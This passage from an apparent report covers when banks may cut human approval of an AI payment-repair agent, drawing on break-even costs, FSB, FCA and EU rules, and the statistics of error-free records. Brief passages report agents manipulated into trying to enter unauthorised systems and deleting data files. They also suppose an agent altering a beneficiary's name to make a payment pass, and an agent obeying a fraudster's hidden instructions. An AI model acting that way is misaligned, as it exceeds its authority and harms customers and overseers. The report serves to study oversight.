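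The rule also explains why some banks keep approving everything an agent proposes. The Asian Banker describes a large international bank whose agent writes rules for detecting card fraud, using systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The bank's fraud team approves every new rule before it takes effect. One bad rule could wrongly block many transactions or let many fraudulent ones through, so the loss per error is large, but the team reviews each rule only once.

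### When the detection rate changes

The break-even rates above are based on reviewers catching 60% of errors, but the experiments suggest that this share can be much lower. The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the share of errors caught if each review still costs $4.

| Detection rate | Break-even, routine | Break-even, hard |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 40% | 3.3% | 1 in 2,000 |
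| 14% | 9.5% | 1 in 700 |
| 5% | 27% | 1 in 250 |

Under the rule, approval becomes harder to justify as reviewers become less attentive, even though the agent is no safer. Suppose the agent gets 1 hard case in 500 wrong and reviewers catch 5% of its errors. If a $4 review prevents an average loss of only $2, it isn't worth paying for. But the bank is still losing about $40 per hard case to the agent's errors. It should improve the review or find a better check before it gives the agent more freedom.

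One option is an automated check, which would leave fewer errors for human reviewers to catch. If it stopped 89% of the agent's errors, as auto mode did with dangerous commands, reviewing hard cases would be worth its cost only if the agent's error rate before the check were above about 1 in 330. This assumes that reviewers would still catch 60% of the remaining errors, which is optimistic if those are the subtle ones. A result on dangerous commands also doesn't show that a similar check would work on payments. Even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

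### What the rule leaves out

An average loss can hide a rare disaster. If one hard-case error in 1,000 cost $10 million and the rest cost $20,000, the average would rise to about $30,000 and the break-even rate would fall to about 1 in 4,500. The bank might see hundreds of errors before a $10 million one. It may also want protection from a loss it could not absorb, even when review costs more than it saves on average.

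The rule also treats each error as a separate event, but software can repeat one mistake across a whole queue. A reviewer who notices the first wrong bank code can stop the agent before it releases the next hundred payments, so that catch is worth far more than $300.

Customers may suffer harm that never appears in the bank's accounts. A delayed payment might cost the bank $300 in staff time and compensation but leave a small firm unable to pay wages. Unfair treatment is even harder to measure in money. An agent that held back more payments for people with foreign names could look accurate on average, and the European Commission's experiment gives little reason to expect reviewers to notice.

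If the law requires a person to approve an action, the bank must pay for that review even when the agent's error rate is below the break-even rate.

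## What do regulators require, and which approvals can no record remove?

Regulators leave banks a lot of room to decide when a person must approve an AI agent's action. The Financial Stability Board's international guidance is voluntary. Its June 2026 draft accepts that a bank might change how people oversee an agent because of the agent's performance, but gives no error rate or length of record that would justify the change. EU law sets firmer limits on some decisions about individuals, such as refusing a loan. Those limits would rarely affect the payment-repair agent, which corrects business payments.

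### The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices

The FSB published the draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version has 12 practices. Four cover how a whole institution governs AI, and eight cover how it manages AI from development to retirement.

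The FSB calls the practices a menu and says that they set no international standard. A bank in Singapore or the United States, for example, must still follow local law and its own supervisor's rules, which may require approvals that the FSB leaves optional. But the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so an examiner might ask a bank why it departed from them.

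The tenth practice is that human oversight should suit the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. In the draft, the FSB counts oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer who has no time to check a bank code, or who must redo every repair they reject, does not meet that standard, even if every payment has a logged approval.

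The draft describes six common forms of oversight, which a bank can combine:

| FSB's term | Meaning | For the payment-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Per-action approval |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or when necessary | Approval of exceptions, or monitoring only |
| AI-in-the-loop | Software helps people monitor, for example by raising alerts | An alert when the agent changes unusually many account numbers |
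| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Managers decide which action classes need approval |
| Kill switch | People can halt the AI or restrict what it does | Staff stop the agent and repair payments themselves |
| Contestability | People affected by an output can appeal | A customer disputes a repair |

The FSB suggests human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. It suggests human-in-command oversight for highly autonomous AI, such as agents. So the FSB wants people to control agents, but it doesn't assume that a person will approve each action.

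### How performance can change the form of oversight

Two suggestions in the FSB's draft come close to earned autonomy. One is that banks define triggers, based on performance metrics or users' requests, for moving between forms of oversight. The other is that banks limit an agent's access to data, outside systems and other agents until they are confident that it can use them safely.

Under the first suggestion, a bank could stop approving routine repairs once it had good evidence that the agent's error rate was below the 2.2% break-even rate. It could use the same kind of trigger to bring approval back if the agent got worse. But the FSB doesn't say how low the error rate must be or how many repairs the bank must check first, so two banks could set very different tests and both claim to follow the draft.

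The draft is more specific about agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money. For transactions above a certain value, it suggests human approval or authorisation by two people, but it leaves the value blank. It also suggests keeping an audit trail of the agents' actions and blocking their direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

A limit based only on value would miss many of the payments where approval is most useful. Suppose 10 of the payment-repair agent's 200 daily payments exceed the limit, but only one of the four hard cases is among them. Approving those 10 payments costs $40 a day and leaves three hard cases unreviewed. If the agent gets 1% of hard cases wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing those three as well would cost $12 a day and prevent an average of $360 a day in losses. A bank that uses a value limit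 would also need other triggers, such as conflicting evidence about who should receive the money.

The FSB also suggests checking whether reviewers do more than click "accept". It wants banks to investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, or override them so often that something seems to be wrong with the agent. This is sensible, but an approval rate alone can't separate a careless reviewer from a good agent:

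| | Careful reviewer, better agent | Careless reviewer, worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 payments | 1 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 14% |
| Average rejections a day | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Approval rate | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The table assumes that neither reviewer rejects a correct repair. If the bank reduced approval because of the 99.7%, its mistake would be much bigger in the second case, where the agent makes four times as many errors. The FSB separately suggests assessing whether the overseers are effective. A bank could do this by planting known errors in the queue.

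### From "synthetic employees" to risk-based triggers

The FSB toughened its guidance on agents in the final version. It cited comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls, according to a report carried by the broadcaster CNA. The final version describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

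Whether a good record can turn off such a trigger depends on what the bank means by risk. If risk means expected loss, it includes the chance of an error, so a better record lowers it. Suppose the bank somehow established that the payment-repair agent gets only 1 hard case in 10,000 wrong. The expected loss on a hard case would fall to $2, less than the $4 cost of a review, and the agent could then act alone. If risk means how bad an error would be, the trigger requires approval however good the record is, because an error on a hard case still costs $20,000.

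A bank could apply the two definitions to different action classes. It might use an agent's performance to decide who approves missing bank codes, but always require a person to approve a changed account number. CNA's report and the articles by DIGIT and PYMNTS do not mention the draft's performance-based triggers, so the new risk-based triggers may add to them or replace them.

The FSB also dropped a comparison between agents and staff. Its June draft suggested that banks adapt their human-resources controls as they use more agents, treating the agents as "synthetic employees". BNY's "digital employees", which have logins and managers, fit that description. The final version instead warns that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions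 and capabilities can change over time, especially when they receive new tools or prompts.

The new wording weakens one argument for earned autonomy. A manager who promotes a clerk relies on the clerk's record and on a reasonable guess about how the clerk will handle something new. A clerk whose job is to reduce failed payments knows not to change a beneficiary's name just to make it match the account, but an agent with the same goal might, because the payment would then go through. The agent could have repaired thousands of missing bank codes correctly without facing that choice.

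One of the FSB's case studies shows that ordinary work can leave much of an agent's behaviour untested. According to DIGIT, tests at a large life insurer found that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. In its draft, the FSB suggests having people deliberately try to make an agent exceed its limits. It also suggests that banks test how agents behave with one another before and after deployment.

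### What the industry objected to

The FSB took comments on the draft until 22 July. Respondents included national banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain (FSB, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents trade associations in Europe, Asia and North America, generally supported the practices but asked the FSB to avoid wording that could imply human oversight in every case (GFMA, 2026).

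GFMA argued that automated controls, alerts, independent testing and comparison with other models may work well for lower-risk uses and internal productivity tools, and considered them easier to sustain than manual reviews that add no value. This fits the break-even calculation for routine repairs. But GFMA based its argument on the risk of the task, not the agent's record, so a bank could skip per-action approval on a low-risk task from the first day.

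Much then depends on how the bank classifies the task. An agent that summarises internal documents easily fits GFMA's description. The payment-repair agent is harder to classify, because even a missing bank code can send a customer's money to the wrong bank. If a bank called the whole job "low-risk" because most payments are routine, it would remove approval from the hard cases too.

GFMA also wanted business teams to test and monitor some lower-risk uses without involving the second line, the staff who oversee risk independently of the business. This would save time, but it could give the people who benefit from an agent's promotion control over the evidence for it. A payments team that saves money by dropping routine reviews may be less inclined than an outsider to look hard for errors that would keep the reviews in place. The FSB's draft offers partial protection by having staff who did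 not help design or develop a system monitor it once it is deployed. Those staff could still belong to the team that gains from lighter approval.

Third, GFMA feared that supervisors would turn the FSB's case studies and suggested methods into requirements, and said that its members already face conflicting AI rules and definitions in some regions. The worry about overlapping guidance is understandable. Hong Kong announced its own framework for AI in banking in the same week as the FSB's final version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). A UK regulator published examples of good practice a few days later. But the flexibility GFMA wants makes banks harder to compare, since each can choose its own threshold for removing approval.

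The final version seems to have kept most of that flexibility. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes it as a practical toolkit that firms can fit to their own circumstances and existing controls. The tougher wording on high-risk uses is also consistent with GFMA's main request, which was for lighter oversight of low-risk uses.

### How a bank could check an action before it takes effect

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* goes further into how approval might work. The bank rejects the "synthetic employees" label and wants firms to concentrate on tracing what agents do, assigning accountability and matching oversight to risk. It says it is building these controls now to support more advanced agents later. The response is a proposal from a bank that wants to use agents, and it gives no trial results.

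JPMorgan suggests that firms consider checking an agent's actions as it works, because tests before deployment may not cover everything an agent later chooses to do. The central question in its scheme is what the agent may do, under what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence. For the payment-repair agent, the process could look like this:

1. The agent proposes to change the account number on a payment. The request carries the agent's own identifier, so nobody can mistake it for an employee's.
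2. Separate software checks whether the change fits the agent's approved purpose and authority. It does not assume that the agent, the payment message or another agent is trustworthy.
3. The software allows the change, blocks it or sends it to a person. Some changes might need approval from two people.
4. The bank records who authorised the change, what authority they had delegated to the agent, and which systems and data the agent used.

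The second step makes a limit enforceable even when the agent misunderstands it. Software that blocks every unapproved account change works whether or not the agent notices that a case is difficult. It can still fail if the bank writes the rule badly or the agent finds a way around it.

JPMorgan Chase proposes that whether an agent should stop or ask a person should depend on the action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity, and effect outside the bank. None of these depends on how often the agent has been right. Filling in a bank code before the payment leaves the bank would score low on all four. Releasing a large payment to a new account could score high, even if the agent had already filled in 10,000 bank codes correctly.

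JPMorgan considers human approval an important safeguard, particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions, but doesn't want a permanent rule that people must approve everything important. It warns that human review has practical limits when agents take many steps or work with other agents. It also suggests that banks study patterns of approvals, changes and overrides to see whether they should adjust their oversight. Based on those patterns, a bank could require less approval after a long run of accepted repairs, or more if it finds that reviewers are approving by habit.

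The record in the fourth step would help with either decision. JPMorgan wants to be able to reconstruct how an agent's authority changed over time. With that history, a bank could compare the agent's errors before and after the bank reduced human approval.

### The UK applies existing rules

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposes no new rules and expects firms to apply existing ones to AI. Its examples of good practice include human oversight that is meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, clear routes for escalating problems, and continued monitoring.

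The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI. These findings concern AI in general, but they matter even more for a promotion. If nobody is responsible for challenging the evidence, a bank might stop requiring approval for an action class simply because the agent has been running for months.

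The FCA also holds firms responsible for how their use of AI affects customers. It wants them to test outcomes across customers with different characteristics, including vulnerable people, so an overall error rate would not be enough. Suppose the payment-repair agent gets 1% of all repairs wrong but 5% of those for customers whose names it often misreads. Its overall error rate is below the 2.2% break-even rate for routine repairs, but the rate for those customers is more than twice the break-even rate. The bank would need to look at their repairs separately before deciding that the agent's record was good enough.

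National Law Review doesn't report any error rate below which a UK bank may drop human approval, or any action that a person must always approve. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. A manager who removes approval must therefore be able to justify trusting the agent's record, though the FCA doesn't prescribe what that record must contain.

### EU limits on decisions about people

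However well an AI agent has performed, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

Despite this right, a bank may make such a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So the bank may be able to drop approval before the decision, but it must keep a person available afterwards, however good its agent's record is.

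A routine signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. So if a bank asks an employee to accept whatever score appears, it can't assume that a person has made the decision.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Banks must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each credit score, so it allows less human approval, but banks must keep the ability to step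 in.

Neither law would normally apply when an agent corrects a bank code on a company's payment. A bank might use the same language model to repair payments and to decide on personal loans, and the model might have an excellent record in both. The bank could let it repair payments without human approval, but would still have to give a refused borrower access to a person.

### Where a permanent limit would apply

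The texts differ in legal force, and none contains a numerical performance test for removing human approval. The table omits the final FSB version because it is unclear from published accounts whether that version kept the draft's performance triggers.

| Text | Status | Can a good record reduce approval? | What stays in place however good the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB draft, June 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Yes, performance can trigger a change in oversight | Nothing mandatory |
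| JPMorgan Chase's response | A bank's proposal | Yes, banks can recalibrate after studying approvals and overrides | Nothing mandatory, though it favours approval for irreversible or high-impact actions |
| FCA examples, as National Law Review reports them | Guidance on existing rules | No specific provision reported | Firms' responsibility for customer outcomes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Performance is not one of the exceptions | Access to a person after many significant automated decisions |
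| EU AI Act, on credit scoring | Law | It does not require approval of each score | People's ability to override and stop the system |

For most of the payment-repair agent's work, the bank would have to set its own limit on what the agent can do without human approval. Over a year of 250 working days, permanently requiring people to approve the four hard cases each day would cost about $4,000, compared with $200,000 for requiring them to approve all 200 daily payments.

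The first rule costs little enough that the bank could keep it even if the agent's record on hard cases looked excellent. It would protect against a rare, very large loss and against a change in the agent after a model update, which can make its old record a poor guide. The second rule is much harder to justify, because reviewing routine repairs can cost more than the losses it prevents.

The FSB suggests that a person should execute payments. If that person had to inspect each payment, the bank would save nothing on review. If they could release 196 routine payment repairs as one batch, labour would cost far less, but they would probably miss one wrong account number, and the bank would lose most of the protection the human step was meant to provide.

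## How many actions without error are enough?

Regulators let banks choose their own performance tests, but any such test needs a minimum number of actions to be statistically sound. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below some limit, a bank needs a number of error-free actions roughly equal to three divided by that limit. The payment-repair agent could meet that standard within a day for routine repairs but would need about nine years for hard cases. Both figures assume that the checked cases are typical of later ones and that reviewers notice every error.

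### The zero-error rule

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, and each action is independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that one action is right is 1 − p, so the chance that n actions in a row are right is (1 − p)^n. A bad agent can have a lucky streak, but a long one is unlikely. The bank therefore picks n so that an agent with error rate p would get through without an error only 5% of the time:

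(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p.

Doctors use the same shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. If a complication has not happened in n operations, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n.

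| Error rate to rule out | Clean actions needed | Working days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 150 |

Showing that an agent's error rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many error-free actions, so a short record proves little. Fifty error-free actions, the length of the AWS scoring window, rule out only error rates above 5.8%. An agent with that error rate would get nearly 12 of its 200 daily payments wrong.

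The bank also has to choose a confidence level. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes 693 actions without error at 50% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. If a bank reports the error rate its agent has "proved" without giving the confidence level, the claim is incomplete.

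### Records with a few errors

An agent that makes one mistake can still pass, but it needs a longer record. The bank calculates the chance that an agent with an error rate exactly at the limit would make at most one error, and increases the number of actions until that chance falls to 5%. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 4,740 actions with one error, or about 6,290 with two.

Allowing a few errors in a longer test can make a bank less likely to reject a good agent. If the bank's limit is 1 error in 1,000 actions, an agent that makes only 1 in 5,000 is five times better than required. Yet it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 actions and so failing a zero-error test. If the bank instead decides at the outset to check 6,290 actions and accept up to two errors, the same agent has an 87% chance of passing. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000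 still has only a 5% chance. The longer test takes 16 more working days of review.

### Routine and hard payments

Ruling out the 2.2% break-even rate for routine repairs takes about 135 clean cases, and the agent handles 196 a day.

The break-even error rate for hard cases is 1 in 3,000, and showing that an agent meets it takes about 9,000 cases without an error. At 4 hard cases a working day, or 1,000 a year, the bank would wait nine years. A single error would extend the wait to about 14 years.

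A bank that kept one record for both kinds of work could trust the agent with hard cases too soon. After 45 working days, the agent would have repaired 9,000 payments, apparently enough to rule out an error rate above 1 in 3,000, but only 180 of them would be hard cases. If all 180 were correct, the bank could only rule out hard-case error rates above about 1 in 60, which is 50 times the break-even rate.

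Combining upper limits from separate records can also make a bank too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism in each limit compounds. Suppose the agent has 1,000 clean actions in each of three equally common action classes. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% for each class, so the average of the three limits is also 0.3%. Applying the rule to all 3,000 actions together gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the average error rate. The bank should use the 0.3% limit to decide on one class and the 0.1% limit to estimate errors across all three.

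### What a Bayesian estimate adds

The zero-error rule does not use what the bank knew before the agent's first action. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible error rate seemed beforehand, and updates it as results arrive. It also gives the probability that the error rate is below the limit, which is what managers usually want to know. The 95% in the zero-error rule is instead the probability that the test would stop an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit.

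The simplest prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean actions, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is then (1 − p)^(n + 1). Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 2,994 clean actions, one fewer than before.

The prior behind this near-identical answer is odd. It assumes the bank thought an error rate of 90% as plausible as one of 1%, and gave the agent only a 1-in-1,000 chance of having an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A bank that had run the agent in shadow mode would know more. Another widely used neutral prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates close to 0 and 100%, and with it only about 1,920 clean actions are enough. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to put real information into the prior.

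A bank can count earlier tests by crediting the agent with clean actions in advance. If the bank believes those tests are worth 2,000 clean actions, the agent needs only 994 more. The credit is easy to calculate but may be hard to defend. A supplier's tests on other banks' payments might deserve all of it or almost none, and there is no formula for deciding which. The bank should at least write the credit down before the trial begins, so that nobody can increase it to rescue a disappointing result.

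The same article warns that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later decisions. The break-even rule compares average costs, so its natural input is the average of the error rates that remain plausible. Under the uniform prior, this average is 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n clean actions. It falls below the break-even rate after 44 routine cases or 2,999 hard ones. A bank that cared only about average cost could therefore stop reviewing hard cases after three clean years instead of nine. The other six years of review help protect the bank from promoting a bad agent that was lucky, which it might reasonably want when each error costs $20,000.

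Neither calculation guarantees error-free work after promotion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior knowledge should expect only a 50:50 chance that a failure-free period will be followed by another of the same length. For that observer, after 135 routine repairs without an error, the chance that all 196 repairs the next day are correct is about 41%, so an error that day would not mean the promotion was a mistake.

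### Errors that come in groups

Actions by the same agent are often not independent. A corporate client might send 50 payments in one file, all with bank codes in an unfamiliar format. If the agent understands the format, it will probably get all 50 right, so the last 49 provide little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

independent actions = actions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

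Here m is the number of actions in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, which ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always matching). With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so a record of 3,000 actions provides as much information as about 278 independent actions.

| Correlation within groups of 50 | Independent actions in a record of 3,000 | Error rate that a clean record rules out |
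|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 870 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.2 | 278 | 1 in 93 |
| 0.5 | 118 | 1 in 39 |
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 20 |

For routine repairs, the correction is manageable. At a correlation of 0.2, the agent would need about 1,460 clean cases instead of 135, which would take seven and a half working days. Hard cases would add a much longer delay, even with a much smaller correction. If they came in groups of five, perhaps from the same fraud campaign, the same correlation would increase the time needed from nine years to 16.

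*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly AI agents' results cluster by task in seven collections of runs, where different agents or repeated runs attempted the same tasks. In six of the collections, the correlation between attempts at the same task was between 0.25 and 0.81. The seventh had only 21 test runs and showed no correlation. In the most extreme case, 520 runs on 13 computer-terminal tasks gave about as much information as 30 independent runs.

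Ignoring this clustering can break a statistical guarantee. Gan and colleagues used a standard method to decide how many runs an automatic judge could assess without human review while getting no more than 20% of its decisions wrong. On one heavily clustered collection, the method assigned 98% of the runs to the judge, with a guarantee that its error rate would exceed the limit no more than 5% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of the tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of them. The guarantee held on mildly clustered collections, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the failure in simulations.

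A bank's correlation may well be lower than these, because two payments in the same file are less alike than two attempts at one task. But the bank can't measure it from a record with no errors, because every group has the same result. Gan and colleagues' remedy is to redraw whole tasks at random to see how much the error rate varies, but redrawing a record with no errors always gives an error rate of zero. The bank has to estimate the correlation from an earlier trial that did contain errors, or cautiously count each file as one action.

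### Restarting the count

Suppose a bank requires 2,995 clean actions and resets the count to zero after each error. Every agent will eventually pass if it can keep trying. An agent that gets exactly 1 action in 1,000 wrong has a 5% chance of reaching 2,995 on each attempt. It needs 20 attempts on average and is more likely than not to pass within 14.

Most attempts end early, so the wait is shorter than 20 full runs. For an agent with error rate p, the average number of actions before the first run of n clean ones is

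((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) ÷ p.

With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 2,995, this comes to about 19,000 actions, or 95 working days for the payment-repair agent. The agent will have made about 19 errors by then, but a risk committee that sees only the latest 2,995 actions will see no errors.

The restart rule still delays worse agents. One that gets 1 action in 500 wrong would need about 200,000 actions on average to pass, or four years. But if a bank tests several agents, or several versions of one agent, it is more likely that one will pass by luck. If 20 agents with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 each made one attempt, one would pass on average, and the bank would be wrong to treat it as the best.

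Restarting the count makes sense if the bank has removed the cause of the error, because the old failures may then reveal little about the corrected agent. Littlewood and Wright (1997) explain in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that safety-critical software is commonly required to have every known fault removed. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see a long run without failures as the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't. If staff correct the payment but leave the agent unchanged, the error belongs in the agent's record.

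### Tests that allow continuous checking

A bank that keeps the full record can still draw the wrong conclusion if it decides when to stop as the trial goes on. It might plan on 2,995 clean actions, extend the trial to 4,740 after one error, and extend it again to 6,290 after a second. An agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests alone, but about a 9% chance if it could pass at any of the three. More extensions would raise that chance further.

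A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. One standard version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The bank names an error rate it can't accept, say 1 in 1,000, and one it would be happy with, say 1 in 5,000. It then keeps a running score of how much better the second rate explains the results:

1. The score starts at 1.
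2. Each correct action multiplies it by 0.9998 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0008, because the better agent is slightly more likely to be right.
3. Each error multiplies it by 0.2, because the better agent is only a fifth as likely to make one.
4. The bank promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

If the agent's true error rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Provided that the errors are independent, this holds however long the trial runs and however often the bank checks the score, even after every payment.

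| Errors so far | Actions needed if the bank fixes the test in advance | Actions needed in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,743 |
| 1 | About 4,740 | About 5,750 |
| 2 | About 6,290 | About 7,770 |

Being able to check the record at any time requires about 25% more actions if the record is clean. In return, an error adds about 2,000 actions to the requirement, but the earlier evidence still counts. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000 would reach the required score after about 6,260 actions on average, or 31 working days.

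The bank can also use the score to reject an agent. If it ends the trial when the score drops to 1 in 20, it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an agent whose true error rate is 1 in 5,000 actions. Two errors in the first 280 actions would end the trial.

### Rare, very large losses

All these tests count a $300 error the same as a $10 million one. If human approval costs $4 per payment and catches 60% of errors, it is worth its cost unless a $10 million loss would occur less than once in 1.5 million payments. Showing that the loss is that rare takes about 4.5 million payments without one, which is 90 years of the payment-repair agent's entire workload. If only hard cases could cause the loss, gathering that evidence would take 4,500 years.

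Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-error rule to self-driving cars and ran into the same problem. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

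*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with the exact formula for a run without failures. They used the bell curve for the figure of 8.8 billion miles, which involves about 96 deaths.

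Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, replied to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), he argued that crashes, which are more common than deaths, might be a better measure, since seat belts and airbags will go on preventing some crashes from becoming fatal. He read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, a distance 100 cars could drive in a year.

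A bank could likewise estimate the risk of a rare large loss by counting wrong account numbers on payments of every size. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is large enough to cost the bank $10 million if it goes to the wrong account, and the agent is no more likely to make a mistake on those payments. If its account-number error rate is below 1 in 1,500, the chance of a $10 million loss is below 1 in 1.5 million per payment. Showing this takes about 4,500 payments with no wrong account numbers, or 23 working days, instead of the 90 years needed to test for the large loss directly. This method works only if the large loss would come from an ordinary mistake on a large payment. Counting mistyped account numbers would not reveal that an agent obeys a fraudster's hidden instructions.

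Software reliability researchers described the limits of testing long before the RAND report. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion operating hours, excluding software faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait more than 100,000 years on average for the first failure.

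Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the frequent ones first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An agent could likewise run for years without encountering the combination of circumstances that leads to its worst mistake.

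Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. The payment-repair agent qualifies because it sees only four hard cases a day but could work through thousands of stored or invented ones over a weekend. Somebody must then check each answer. At $4 a case, checking 9,000 answers would cost $36,000, nine times what the bank spends each year on approving hard cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once computers make testing cheap, the main doubt becomes whether the test itself is correct. An answer key that is wrong once in 1,000 cases can't reliably show that an agent's error rate is 1 in 3,000.

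A strong prior would shorten the trial, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who can test software for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe beforehand that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure in order to believe it afterward. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list, reaches a similar conclusion about cars. Its writer and colleagues had reworked the RAND problem to include the precautions developers take before any driving, and found that strong claims were still hard to prove.

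A more modest approach is to ask only about the next few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft type. Test flights may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet, even though they can't show that the aircraft will never fail. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars, where each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of running without failure for a set period.

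For the payment-repair agent, the stages would be short. After a year with 1,000 hard cases and no errors, a bank using the uniform prior could be 90% confident that the next 111 would also be error-free. It could let the agent release those 111 payments without approval, which would take about 28 working days, and check them all afterwards. If it found no errors, it could allow 123 in the next stage. Each stage has a 10% chance of at least one error, so the chance of getting through seven in a row is slightly less than 50%. Staging limits how many payments the agent can get wrong before the bank finds out, but one wrong payment could still cost $10 million unless the bank also caps their value.

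## Does a clean record only reflect easy cases?

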